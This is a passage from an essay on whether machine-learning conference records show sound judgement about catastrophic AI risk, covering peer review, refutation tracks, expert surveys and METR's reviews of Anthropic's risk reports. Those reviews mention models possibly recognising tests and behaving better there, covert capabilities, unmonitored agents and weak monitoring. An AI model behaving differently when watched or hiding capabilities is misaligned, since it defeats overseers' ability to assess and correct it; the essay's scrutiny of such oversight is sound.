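The funder Open Philanthropy sought reviews of a whole chain of argument outside the conferences. The argument is in a report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, which breaks the case for an existential catastrophe into six premises and gives each a probability. *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* includes a question, found on no conference form, about whether the probability reviewers get by multiplying their answers differs from the one they would have given directly.

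The question is useful because a long chain of premises can mislead in either direction. Six premises at 80% each give 26%, while six at 90% give 53%, so a reader who lowers every estimate slightly ends up with a much lower result. Each probability must also assume that the earlier premises are true, and a reader who forgets this may count the same doubt several times. But breaking a story into steps can also expose some that seemed certain only because nobody had stated them. If the two estimates differ, at least one is wrong, and the reviewer has to find out which.

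Premise 3 is therefore true in a limited sense. Conference reviewers examine claims that bear on catastrophic risk, and occasionally a whole argument for it. They test theorems and experiments most strictly, but few researchers on either side base their confidence mainly on those. The two sides disagree most about the forecast. It also gets the weakest test from reviewers, because an author can avoid stating it by writing "could" and a reviewer can approve the paper without having a view on how likely the catastrophe is.

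## What happens to criticism after acceptance

A weak check before publication would matter less if researchers reliably corrected mistakes afterwards. Premise 4 of the argument from standing assumes that they meet Longino's uptake condition, which requires criticism to change what a community believes.

An ICML author can answer a reviewer in 5,000 characters without changing any of the paper's claims. Researchers can also keep citing a paper long after somebody has refuted it. Doc2Vec, a method for turning documents into lists of numbers, comes from a 2014 paper with nearly 14,000 citations. One of the paper's two authors has said publicly that the other's results were not reproducible. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track*, point out that readers can learn this only by piecing together comments scattered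 across the internet. Some people who cite the paper may know about the problem, and may be citing it to criticize it, but the rest get no warning.

### Why a single decision gives weak uptake

A journal editor can hold a paper back until the authors make a correction, but a conference committee disbands after its one decision. When a rejected paper is submitted elsewhere, the reviews don't go with it. ICLR's reviews are public, but reviewers must not search for the papers they are reviewing, so the next committee normally doesn't see the earlier criticism.

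Resubmission gives a flawed paper several chances to get through review with its error unnoticed. Suppose each committee has four independent reviewers, each with a 25% chance of noticing the error. The committee then has a 68% chance of noticing it. If the authors submit the paper unchanged to three conferences in turn, the chance that at least one committee misses the error is 1 − 0.68³, or 69%.

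Many authors do revise, and resubmission also rescues good work. In 2024, NeurIPS rejected a paper on making safety training go deeper in language models, and ICLR gave it a best paper award in 2025. Its senior author said that the key contributions had not changed significantly. The second committee may well have been right, but the authors did not have to satisfy the first one to get the paper accepted.

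Critics have even less influence over a paper once a conference has accepted it. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, the largest conferences generally have no editorial board that can remove a flawed paper and no way for authors or trusted outsiders to attach a correction. Nobody can force authors to withdraw a paper, and they seldom do so voluntarily, even when they admit a mistake.

A formula in an influential OpenAI paper from NeurIPS 2020 shows how a correction can exist without much uptake. The paper concerns best-of-n sampling, in which a language model writes n answers and a second model picks the one it rates highest. Researchers want to know how far this selection moves the model from its original behaviour, and they measure the distance with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical. The paper gave the distance as an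 equation:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

Later researchers showed that this is only an upper bound. A small example is enough to check it. If a model has two possible answers, each with probability ½, best-of-two selection picks the better one ¾ of the time. The true distance is ¾ log(3/2) + ¼ log(1/2), or 0.131, but the formula gives 0.193, which is nearly 50% higher.

The error shrinks when a model has many possible answers, each unlikely, so it may have made little difference to results on long texts. But several later studies relied on the equation, and Schaeffer and colleagues know of no attempt to check whether correcting it would change those studies' results.

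### The proposal for a refutations track

In June 2025, Schaeffer and his co-authors proposed that NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR open a track for papers that challenge earlier ones, with its own reviewing standards and the same prestige as other tracks. The conference would link each critique to the paper it criticises, and that paper's authors would take part in the review.

Their main evidence is a list of prominent papers that other researchers have contested, including two winners of ICML's Outstanding Paper award. The 2022 winner, *Privacy for Free*, was about data condensation, which replaces a large training set with a small synthetic one. It claimed that models trained this way could perform well while protecting the privacy of people in the original data.

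Nicholas Carlini, Vitaly Feldman and Milad Nasr replied in a preprint. They objected that statistical tests showed no improvement in privacy over a naive baseline, that a standard method from 2016 did better than the new one, and that the theory proved nothing useful because it assumed something stronger than what it concluded. The first two objections concern comparisons that reviewers routinely ask for, and reviewers could have found the third problem by reading the proof. The paper had passed both ordinary review and the selection for an award.

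Schaeffer and colleagues report no reply from the award winners, and they concede that anecdotes of this kind probably have two sides. Another reason for caution is that co-authors of the proposal had written the refutation in three of its five main examples. For instance, Francesco Orabona, one of the proposal's fourteen co-authors, argued in a blog post that the core contribution of ICML's 2023 winner was eight years old. The *Privacy for Free* case doesn't have this problem. Still, a handful of chosen cases can't show how often refuted papers keep their standing.

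Schaeffer and colleagues think it is impractical to prevent such mistakes through better reviewing. They cite weak incentives, a shortage of qualified reviewers, and a schedule of several weeks, which they say is too short to find a deep flaw and prove that it matters. They also know of no better system for sorting so many papers by a deadline.

Some errors can be expected to get through peer review. The proposed refutations track would draw on the same overstretched pool of reviewers, but judging a refutation is easier than finding the flaw. The critic has already spent months on the paper and tells the reviewer where to look, whereas the reviewers in Nihar Shah's planted-error experiment had to find the errors themselves.

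One of three objections that Schaeffer and colleagues consider is that the main track already accepts important critiques. In 2021 it gave an award to a paper by Rishabh Agarwal and colleagues, who re-examined more than 16 publications in deep reinforcement learning (training by trial and error with neural networks) and found that many of the new algorithms were not the improvements their authors had claimed. But some of those publications were up to six years old, and other researchers had been building on them. Critiques with less dramatic findings often go to reviewers who don't care about the criticized paper or who have ties to its authors. One researcher found that a much-discussed new training algorithm had beaten a badly tuned baseline, but he wrote this up only on Twitter because he thought the field would not value a publication about it.

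Another objection is that the track would attract petty or hostile submissions. Under the proposal, papers that only nitpick would be rejected, and the rest would be judged partly by the influence of the work they criticise.

The last objection is that refutations can be wrong. Critics of one defence against adversarial attacks (inputs altered to fool a model) claimed that it was not robust, then found errors in their own experiments and had to revise their claims. Schaeffer and colleagues answer that refutations would need strict review and perhaps several rounds of exchange with the original authors. That is sensible, but it would bring back the slow, open-ended process that conferences are meant to avoid.

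Even a successful refutation track would reach few papers. If about 27% of the 5,290 papers that NeurIPS accepted in 2025 contain a potentially substantive mistake, the rate Bianchi and colleagues found in their audit, then more than 1,400 papers do. A track that published 40 refutations a year, the number of papers the position track accepted in 2025, would cover under 3% of them. Most of those mistakes need a correction note rather than a whole paper, so a simple way to attach errata might help the ordinary paper more than the track would.

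### What NeurIPS set up in 2026

NeurIPS has not opened a refutations track. The nearest thing to one is its call for reproducibility papers, listed in NeurIPS's *2026 Conference*. The Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge, which Joelle Pineau started at ICLR 2018, became an official NeurIPS track after eight editions. According to NeurIPS's *MLRC 2026*, this is the challenge's first dedicated home inside a major machine learning conference.

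NeurIPS's *Call for Reproducibility Papers* invites studies of whether published claims can be reproduced and hold more generally. Confirmations are as welcome as failures, which reduces the incentive to find fault. Each study must examine one or more papers published at a leading conference or journal since 2025.

The journal TMLR does the reviewing. To qualify, a study must be accepted by TMLR, with minor revisions at most, between June 2025 and the end of September 2026. The challenge organisers then make a light check that it fits the track and decide whether it gets a talk or a poster. Accepted papers don't appear in the NeurIPS proceedings and can be presented only in Sydney, although the 2026 conference also meets in Atlanta and Paris.

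This meets part of the proposal. Critics get an audience at a leading conference, and their reviewers work for TMLR, a journal that explicitly invites such studies and has no yearly deadline of its own to rush them. Because the call covers whether claims generalise, a critic can accept a paper's numbers and still dispute its conclusion.

Neither of the two ICML award winners would qualify as a target, since both predate 2025. A purely conceptual critique would be hard to fit in, because reproducibility has to be the central focus. The call gives the criticised authors no special role and doesn't provide for linking the critique to the original paper or correcting that paper. Someone who finds the original in the proceedings may never learn that a later study failed to reproduce it.

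Premise 4 is therefore weak where the argument from standing most depends on it. Criticism does change some papers before acceptance, and a strong refutation can change a field. But a refuted paper stays on its authors' records, usually keeps any award it won, and still counts in full toward their publication totals.

### Criticism outside the conferences

Much of the criticism of accepted papers appears outside the conference. A preprint, like the one criticizing *Privacy for Free*, can set out a full technical argument within weeks, but no independent expert has to check it first. The criticized researchers can point out that their paper passed review and the critique has not.

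Public comments on ICLR submissions appear alongside the paper, though few people read them. Schaeffer used one to allege that contradictory evidence had been deliberately left out of an ICLR 2025 submission. The area chair then recommended rejection, but someone more senior overruled the recommendation, and the paper received a spotlight. Readers of the final programme would see only the spotlight, whether or not Schaeffer was right.

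One advantage of online forums over proceedings is that authors can amend what they wrote. In 2023, Alex Turner added a warning to the original forum post about power-seeking, where later readers would see it. But no rule required him to do so, and in a public argument an author's following can matter more than the evidence.

Newsletter writers can criticise documents that no conference would review. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* examines a long report by the AI company Anthropic on the dangers of its own models. It discusses an incident in which AI agents with access to sensitive resources ran unmonitored. Mowshowitz could choose his own questions and needed nobody's permission to publish, but he couldn't criticise the parts of the report that Anthropic had withheld from the public.

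Commissioned review is meant to solve that problem. The organisation behind a claim invites a particular reviewer and shares material that it won't publish. Open Philanthropy commissioned reviews of Joe Carlsmith's report, though in that case the whole argument was public.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. In October 2026 it published a review of one section of the report that Mowshowitz had criticised. The section concerns misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims its developers did not intend. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low for the period up to 15 July. In February it had rated the risk very low.

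METR had to judge whether that rating was right. This is a forecast about catastrophe, the kind of claim that conference reviewers test least.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) defends the rating with eight claims. The first is that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities (abilities to do harm unnoticed). Others are that the misalignment Anthropic knows about would do little harm, that severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably stop much of the harm from the remaining kinds of misalignment. Anthropic also lists ways it could be wrong. For example, models may recognise tests more often than it believes and behave better in them than elsewhere.

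Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* only on the internal version of the report and ran no tests of their own. They described their review as "relatively lightweight". Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because they trusted the safeguards or the alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Some examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

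The reviewers accepted the conclusion but rejected much of the support for it. This matters because the support determines whether the conclusion can extend to later models. If a model is harmless because it can't do much damage, that offers no reassurance about a more capable one, but if it is harmless because its training gave it the intended aims, a successor trained in the same way might be harmless too.

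The review could not determine whether the models were misaligned. Jurkovic and colleagues were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk if there had been one, so a low estimate from such methods is weak evidence that the risk is low.

METR had judged a conclusion separately from its support before. In May, METR (2026) reviewed a different section of Anthropic's February report, on the danger of AI automating research and development. It agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of evidence from outside the report, including its own tests. It would probably have disagreed if it had relied on the report alone. It also found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no".

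Before METR published that review, Anthropic had prepared a revised version of its risk report, and METR expected the public report to include the changes. METR (2026) described a similar sequence in March, when it reviewed two versions of another Anthropic risk report. Criticism of an accepted conference paper normally has less effect than this. The criticism would have had a greater effect if Anthropic also changed how it monitors or trains its models, but a corrected report doesn't show whether it did.

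### METR's review and conference review compared

| | Conference review | METR's October review |
|---|---|---|
| Access | The paper; appendices and code if the reviewer chooses to look | The internal report, including material withheld from the public |
| Time | Four weeks at ICML for five or six papers | Appeared 67 days after the public report |
| Independence | Organisers assign reviewers and exclude those with conflicts of interest | Anthropic could veto or redact the review, and did neither |
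| Responsibility | Reviewers stay anonymous | Three people signed it |
| Second opinion | Several reviewers for each paper | One team |

The 67 days show a weakness of both systems, though they don't measure effort. The review concerned models as they stood in mid-July but came out in late October, and three months is a long time for an argument that depends on limited capabilities.

Anthropic's right of veto is a more serious weakness, even if the company never used it. Jurkovic and colleagues say they made only minor changes after the company's comments and did not change their conclusions. But if a company can block a bad review, the published reviews may be more favourable than those written. NeurIPS and ICML have a milder form of the same problem, because rejected authors decide whether the reviews of their papers become public.

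In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) answers no. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would have to decline the audit, that METR has too few staff, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. The last point is hard to dispute, since METR can only publish its disagreement, while a conference committee can reject a paper.

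The ties don't show that this review was biased, and its harsh criticism of Anthropic's evidence is some evidence against bias. Readers also know who the three reviewers are and can hold them to their judgement later, which nobody outside the conference can do with the anonymous reviewers of *Privacy for Free*. However, a named reviewer who hopes for further access has a reason to stay on good terms with the company, and anonymity protects conference reviewers from this pressure.

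With only one team, nobody can tell how much the verdict depended on who gave it, either. NeurIPS has at least measured how often its committees disagree. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, gives a reason to expect auditors to disagree too. There are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and companies rarely make standardised claims that an auditor could clearly confirm or refute.

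According to a Japanese news report by Akinai (2026), new terms announced on 15 October give six METR staff nearly the same access to internal tools and systems as Anthropic's own risk team, and Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis. METR published the first results in November, in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It again agreed that the risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

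Better access did not make the evidence public. Anthropic kept the right to redact confidential information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a companion study of how far AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could disclose the redactions and describe in general terms what was missing. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so outside experts might have read it differently, but they can't examine it.

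## What a record of accepted papers says about a view on risk

People who cite a researcher's papers in a debate about catastrophe assume premise 5, that a record of accepted papers is evidence about how well a person judges risk. They rarely claim that reviewers checked the researcher's forecast. To see how strong the record is as evidence, it helps to start with what one acceptance shows about one claim.

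### What one acceptance adds

Suppose that 70% of submissions to a conference have a sound central claim, and that the conference accepts 28% of those papers and 15% of the rest. These numbers are invented, but they give an overall acceptance rate of 24.1%, close to the NeurIPS rate in 2025. Out of 1,000 submissions, the conference accepts 196 of the 700 sound papers and 45 of the 300 unsound ones, so about 81% of the 241 accepted papers are sound.

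Acceptance raises the chance that the claim is sound from 70% to 81% because committees accept sound papers nearly twice as often as unsound ones. In general,

odds after acceptance = odds before × (acceptance rate if the claim is sound / acceptance rate if it is not)

Here the odds rise from 7/3 to 7/3 × 28/15, or about 4.4 to 1, which is again 81%.

Suppose the paper's introduction says that humans will keep control of AI, and a reader gives this claim a 70% chance of being true. If reviewers ignore the sentence, they are equally likely to accept the paper whether the sentence is true or false. The ratio of those two probabilities is 1, so the reader's figure stays at 70%. It would still be 70% if forty accepted papers repeated the sentence and reviewers ignored it each time.

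Acceptance can then matter only indirectly, by showing that the author is careful and well informed enough for unreviewed opinions to deserve more trust.

### The case for trusting a long record

Luck can't easily explain a researcher's forty acceptances, because the quirks of individual committees mostly cancel out. Someone with that record can design experiments, knows what current methods do well, and has usually seen models fail in ways nobody predicted. That experience helps in judging both frightening and reassuring claims about AI. At about four reviews per paper, the researcher has also received some 160 reviews on the accepted versions alone, more expert criticism than most commentators on AI risk ever receive.

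Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) make a moderate version of this case in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They argue that AI researchers are among the people best placed to make educated guesses about AI because they know the technology well and have watched it progress, but add that these researchers are experts in AI, not in forecasting.

Averaging over a career reduces the effect of luck, but the average still reflects only what committees respond to. Suppose 90% of a careful researcher's papers have a sound central claim, compared with 50% of a careless researcher's. At the invented acceptance rates used earlier, committees would accept 26.7% of the careful researcher's papers and 21.5% of the careless one's. If each submits 100 papers, the careless researcher has at least as many acceptances about 22% of the time. If the careless researcher submits 125 papers and the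 careful one 100, their expected numbers of acceptances are about equal.

A long record of accepted papers is strong evidence that a researcher is productive and can satisfy reviewers. It is weaker evidence of care, and it is evidence of good judgement on other subjects, such as risk, only to the extent that the researcher's skills carry over to them.

### How an outsider can judge experts

In *Experts* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman asked how a novice can reasonably choose between two experts who disagree. He identified five kinds of evidence the novice could use, and conference standing belongs mainly to one of them.

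| Evidence about an expert | What a reader could look for in a dispute over AI risk | What conference standing adds |
|---|---|---|
| Arguments | Whether each side answers the other's objections | Little, since few papers argue about catastrophe |
| Agreement from other experts | How many agree, and whether they reached the view separately | Little, since reviewers seldom vote on the view |
| Credentials and appraisals | Degrees, posts, prizes and publications | This is what standing consists of |
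| Interests and biases | Who gains if people believe the claim | Nothing, if reviewers share the bias |
| Track record | Earlier predictions that people can now check | Little, unless the papers made such predictions |

Goldman treats a credential as a form of agreement. Established members of a field grant it when they are satisfied that someone has mastered the methods and facts they consider basic. A conference record fits this description well, but it carries the reviewers' authority only on matters they are competent to judge. Machine learning reviewers can vouch for someone's experiments, but they have no special competence to assess that person's judgement of how governments will behave in a crisis.

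A novice can also compare how two experts argue. If one answers every objection and the other keeps repeating a claim that the first has rebutted, that is some evidence that the first knows more, even though the novice may not understand the technical details. Goldman warns that a polished debater can imitate this kind of performance.

Counting heads is harder than it looks. If researchers X and Y both believe a hypothesis H, their agreement multiplies the odds of H by two fractions:

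P(X believes H if H is true) / P(X believes H if H is false)

P(Y agrees with X if H is true) / P(Y agrees with X if H is false)

If Y is just as likely to follow X when X is wrong as when X is right, the lower fraction is 1 and Y's agreement adds nothing. This is true even if Y follows X only 40% of the time, as long as the rate is the same in both cases. Machine learning researchers often share supervisors, employers and reading lists, so a hundred researchers who agree may represent far fewer independent judgements.

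Coady replies in *When experts disagree* that Goldman's principle is not true in general and that Goldman's formal argument for it rests on an illegitimate assumption. Followers can add evidence if they are good at choosing whom to follow, because they will agree with X more often when X is right. By Goldman's formula, the lower fraction would then exceed 1. Readers who want to count researchers therefore need some idea of how those researchers formed their views.

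Shared interests cause a similar problem. Goldman cites research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of studies sponsored by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Many AI researchers work for companies that would lose money if governments restricted their products, and many safety researchers depend on funders who already think the danger is serious. Agreement within a group is weaker evidence if everyone in it has the same incentive, though the incentive doesn't prove them wrong.

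Goldman thinks track records may be a novice's best evidence. Few people can work out whether a solar eclipse will be visible from Santa Fe in 2130, but anyone there on the day can check. Someone who keeps making such predictions correctly must know something that others don't.

Forecasts of catastrophe are hard to test against outcomes. Suppose one forecaster gives a 1% chance of catastrophe by 2040 and another gives 50%. If no catastrophe happens by then, the result favours the lower estimate by only about two to one (0.99 to 0.50). A catastrophe would favour the higher estimate by fifty to one, but that evidence would come too late to be useful. Readers therefore have to rely on questions that will be settled sooner, such as how quickly AI will reach a particular milestone, and then judge whether skill at those carries over to forecasting catastrophe.

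### Which field the question belongs to

Linus Pauling won Nobel Prizes for chemistry and for his campaign against nuclear weapons, then told people that huge doses of vitamin C could treat cancer. In *Epistemic Trespassing* (2019), the philosopher Nathan Ballantyne uses him as an example of an expert who passes judgement in a field where he lacks competence. Ballantyne defines a field by its questions, not by university departments. An expert in a field needs enough relevant evidence to answer its questions reliably or responsibly, and enough skill to interpret that evidence well.

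Many questions need evidence or skills from several fields, and Ballantyne calls these hybridized. For example, geologists, palaeontologists, climatologists and oceanographers all study what caused the extinction that killed the dinosaurs. Catastrophic AI risk is also a hybridized question. Machine learning bears on whether training could produce systems with dangerous aims, computer security on what those systems could reach, and economics and political science on whether companies and governments would stop them. Turning all this into a probability takes forecasting skill. Of the four kinds of claim in an argument about catastrophe, conference papers give a researcher practice mainly with theorems and experiments.

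Ballantyne examines three defences that a trespassing expert might offer, and both sides of the AI debate could use each of them.

- *The other field has nothing relevant to add.* A dismissive researcher might treat all theoretical work on AI goals as empty speculation, and an alarmed one might think economists have nothing to teach about a superhuman system.
- *My own field's evidence settles the question.* One researcher might cite the failures of current models, and another their rapid improvement.
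- *My skills carry over.* Either might say that anyone who can build these systems can judge where they will lead.

He thinks these defences are available much less often than experts suppose. For example, if one field's evidence settled the matter, somebody should be able to explain why informed people still argue about it.

Psychologists have tested whether skills carry over to new tasks. In an experiment first run in 1908 and repeated in 1941, boys who had learned how water bends light needed fewer shots than other boys to hit an underwater target after the experimenters changed its depth. But the new task was very similar to the old one. Researchers have found much weaker evidence that skills transfer between very different tasks, and people sometimes apply a familiar method where it doesn't belong. When experimenters told schoolchildren that a ship carried 26 sheep and 10 goats and asked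 for the captain's age, about three quarters gave a number.

In the study most relevant to AI risk, historians and high school students interpreted conflicting documents about a battle in the American Revolution. Specialists in American history did best, but historians of other subjects still did better than the students. A machine learning researcher judging catastrophic risk may be in a similar position to those other historians, with an advantage over most people but without a specialist's knowledge. Unlike in the study, though, there may be no specialists to defer to, because nobody has a record of correctly predicting AI catastrophes.

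Critics dispute the idea of trespassing itself. The Noahpinion newsletter article *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?* asks who gets to define the boundaries of expertise. Defining fields by their questions partly answers this objection, since no department then owns a subject, but someone still has to decide which evidence is relevant. Ballantyne feels free to dismiss astrology without mastering it. Machine learning researchers could ignore AI safety theory too if it were as empty as astrology, but whether it is empty is part of what the two sides dispute.

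Levy and Varley argue in *Mind the guardrails* that people who judge questions outside their field have the relevant skills and evidence more often than philosophers have recognised. But these people also need a good sense of when and to whom to defer, which includes taking other people's opinions and the shape of existing debates very seriously. By this standard, a researcher who has read the best opposing arguments and can explain where they fail deserves more trust than one with the same honours who has not.

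### Why machine learning skill is necessary but not sufficient

A complete answer about catastrophic risk requires knowledge of machine learning, because every forecast depends on assumptions about what AI systems will be able to do and how training will shape them. Without that knowledge, people can easily assume that a system must want whatever its reward function measures, a mistake Alex Turner warned about, or take a temporary weakness of today's models for a permanent limit.

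Contributors can still have different knowledge. An economist can argue that *if* AI replaces most labour, governments will depend less on their citizens, and leave others to judge whether AI will do so. Ballantyne counts such conditional claims as part of an expert's own field. He also recommends collaboration, so that someone from the other field can test an answer before anyone holds it confidently.

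Machine learning skill isn't enough to judge the risk, because two equally skilled researchers can agree on everything about current systems and still differ enormously about it. They may disagree about whether a dangerous system would give some warning, whether competing companies would heed it, or how much to trust a long chain of reasoning.

### What surveys of conference authors found

Researchers who survey AI experts often define an expert as someone who has published at a conference. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) used this definition for a survey begun in 2019, which contacted all 2,652 authors who had published at ICML and NeurIPS in 2018. The rule is clear, and the organisers can't adjust it to favour one opinion, but it selects people for their skill at research rather than at forecasting.

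Grace and colleagues used the same approach on a larger scale in October 2023. They looked for everyone who had published in 2022 at NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, two other AI conferences or the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. They reached 18,459 working email addresses, offered $50 for taking part, and received 2,778 responses, a response rate of 15%. They described the subject vaguely in the invitations to avoid attracting only people with strong views.

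Different respondents, chosen at random, answered different versions of the question about human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power.

| What would cause the outcome | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |

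The answers in the bottom row are inconsistent with those in the top row. Losing control of advanced AI is only one of the ways AI advances could cause the outcome, so it can't be more likely than all of them together. Yet the median in the bottom row was twice that in the top row, and the difference in means is unlikely to be due to chance. Naming a specific danger probably made it easier to imagine.

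Wording had even larger effects on dates. Respondents' combined forecast gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming people at every *task* by 2047. It gave the same chance of machines being able to take over every *occupation* only by 2116, even though an occupation is largely a set of tasks. On the question about tasks, the 50% point was 17 years away for respondents asked to name a year for a given probability, and 34 years away for those asked to give a probability for a set year.

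These inconsistencies make it unwise to treat 5% as a measurement of the danger. But a majority gave extinction or a comparable outcome at least a 5% chance across all four questions on the subject, so the inconsistencies don't show that the concern itself is an accident of wording. The survey is good evidence against both the claim that AI researchers in general consider the risk negligible and the claim that they consider catastrophe likely.

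Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports criticism that the survey may have leaned towards an alarmist view. Open Philanthropy, which has funded work on AI risk, paid for the survey. Katja Grace, who led it for the research group AI Impacts, replies in the group's *FAQ* that people have underestimated the survey's methods because of misunderstandings. By then she had run another round in 2024 but had not yet published the results.

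Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that only 3% of researchers, answering an open question, said existential risk worried them most. This doesn't contradict the medians, because someone can put the chance of extinction at 5% and still worry more about misinformation, which is already happening.

Grace and colleagues also found that neither respondents' citation counts nor their years in the field had a significant effect on their forecasts of when machines would outperform people at every task. This can't show whose forecasts were more accurate, but it is some reason to doubt that eminent researchers foresee the future more clearly, since one might then expect their forecasts to differ from everyone else's.

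The respondents' combined forecast gave even odds that AI would produce proofs worthy of the top mathematics journals within 22 years, and solutions to famous unsolved problems within 27. Both had happened by late 2026, roughly two decades early. An early arrival was always possible, but two errors this large in the same direction are a poor start to a track record. They don't show that the respondents also underestimated the chance of catastrophe, because faster progress could bring better safeguards as well as more dangerous systems.

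### Familiarity with the arguments

Perhaps conference authors would judge the risk better if they knew more of the literature on it. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) asked 111 people how well they knew several concepts from machine learning and AI safety. Most of the people he emailed were NeurIPS authors. About 10% of those he emailed responded, and about two thirds of the respondents were academics.

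Instrumental convergence is the idea that systems with very different goals would seek the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on. Among respondents, 63% overall and 70% of academics had never heard of it or had only heard the name. (Field writes in the abstract that only 21% had heard of the idea, but that is the share who knew it well or fairly well.) Unfamiliarity extended beyond safety, since 41% of all respondents said the same of Markov random fields, a standard machine learning tool.

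People who knew more about instrumental convergence were less likely to think that others overstate catastrophic risks, but the correlation was only −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in their answers. Of those who knew about scalable oversight (ways to supervise AI systems more capable than people), 15% agreed that we can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest.

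Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research rather than disagreement with it. The survey supports this only weakly. People who are already worried have more reason to read about safety. About ten respondents were safety researchers, mostly from the fellowship that supported the survey, and they may account for much of the correlation. Knowing a field's vocabulary also doesn't make its claims true, as Ballantyne's example of astrology shows. When Field had respondents read short passages about AI, their opinions barely changed, though the groups were too small to rule out a modest effect.

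The survey does weaken premise 5 in another way. Most people selected largely for their machine learning credentials did not know a central concept in the debate about catastrophe. So a reader can't assume that an eminent researcher who dismisses the risk has found a flaw in the main argument for it, or that one who is alarmed has considered the replies.

### Other ways to choose the experts

*AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) is an interview study about whether AI could rapidly speed up its own development. It invited 182 researchers, and 25 agreed to take part. Seven of the 25 had written on the question or a related technology, eight came from relevant conference workshops, and ten came through recommendations and professional contacts.

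*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) recruited 272 experts in 37 countries for a Delphi study, in which experts answer in rounds and can revise their answers after seeing other participants' responses. Participants could qualify with two years in a relevant role, such as a job at an AI laboratory or a government AI agency, or with at least three substantial research contributions in AI governance. Its category of "catastrophic" harm starts at $100 billion in financial losses, far short of human extinction, so its results aren't directly comparable with those of Grace and colleagues.

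These methods find people who have thought about the subject, which conference authorship doesn't guarantee. But someone who expects AI to be harmless is less likely to spend years studying how it could go wrong, so choosing people who work on risk may over-represent those who are worried. The same problem affects the survey by Grace and colleagues, in which respondents who had thought a lot about the effects of smarter-than-human machines gave extinction a median chance of 9%, compared with 5% for those who had thought little. Thinking more may have improved the first group's judgement, or they may have thought more because they were worried.

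(The same survey reports that 71% of those who had thought a lot gave an extremely bad outcome more than a 10% chance. That can't be right as printed, because it also gives this group a median of 5% for that outcome.)

There is no neutral definition of an expert on catastrophic risk. Surveys of conference authors and of risk specialists are both worth reading, and a conclusion that appears in both is safer to rely on than one that depends on which group is surveyed.

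### The same test for both sides

Named researchers disagree far more than the survey medians suggest. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) lists estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe ranging from 0% for Yann LeCun, through about 50% for Geoffrey Hinton and Paul Christiano, to almost 100% for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Roman Yampolskiy. LeCun and Hinton shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's most prestigious prize, for their work on neural networks. Their records are an excellent reason to listen to either of them on what such networks can learn, but can't be a strong reason to believe both of their risk estimates, because the estimates contradict each other.

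Averaging the five estimates doesn't solve the problem. The average is about 60%, twelve times the usual median among conference authors, but it falls to about 33% without Yudkowsky and Yampolskiy. People who publish a personal estimate of catastrophe that others repeat are also not a random sample of any group.

The extreme estimates also need the strongest support. To justify 0%, LeCun would have to rule out every route to catastrophe, including those nobody has thought of yet, and to justify almost 100%, Yudkowsky and Yampolskiy would have to show that nearly every way of avoiding it will fail. Accepted papers on other subjects can't establish either conclusion, however many there are. An estimate of 50% is less extreme, but it still needs an argument for why the risk isn't much lower, such as 5%.

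A busy reader can reasonably use researchers' standing to decide whose arguments to look at first. Standing can also add some weight to a technical premise, such as a claim about whether a training method is likely to keep improving. It adds very little weight to a researcher's final estimate of the probability of a risk, whether the researcher is LeCun or Hinton.

### Critics without conference papers

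A lack of standing can't count much against a forecast if standing adds little to it. A lack of conference papers is evidence about someone's competence only to the extent that a competent person in that position would have published at these conferences. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 90% of competent specialists in training methods have a conference paper, compared with 20% of incompetent ones. Having no paper then multiplies the odds of competence by 0.10/0.80, or one eighth. Among economists, the figures might be 5% and 1%, so having no paper would multiply the odds by 0.95/0.99, which barely changes them.

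An outsider who claims to have found a flaw in a standard algorithm therefore has more to prove than one who argues that governments respond slowly to new dangers. This fits Longino's tempered equality and applies equally to outsiders who think the danger is exaggerated and those who think researchers are ignoring it.

Outsiders can also raise doubts that turn out to matter, as the online critic of Turner's theorem about power did. But being an outsider isn't evidence of insight, and many outsiders misunderstand how AI systems work. A reader who can't tell which ones do should check whether machine learning researchers have examined the technical premises and what they found.
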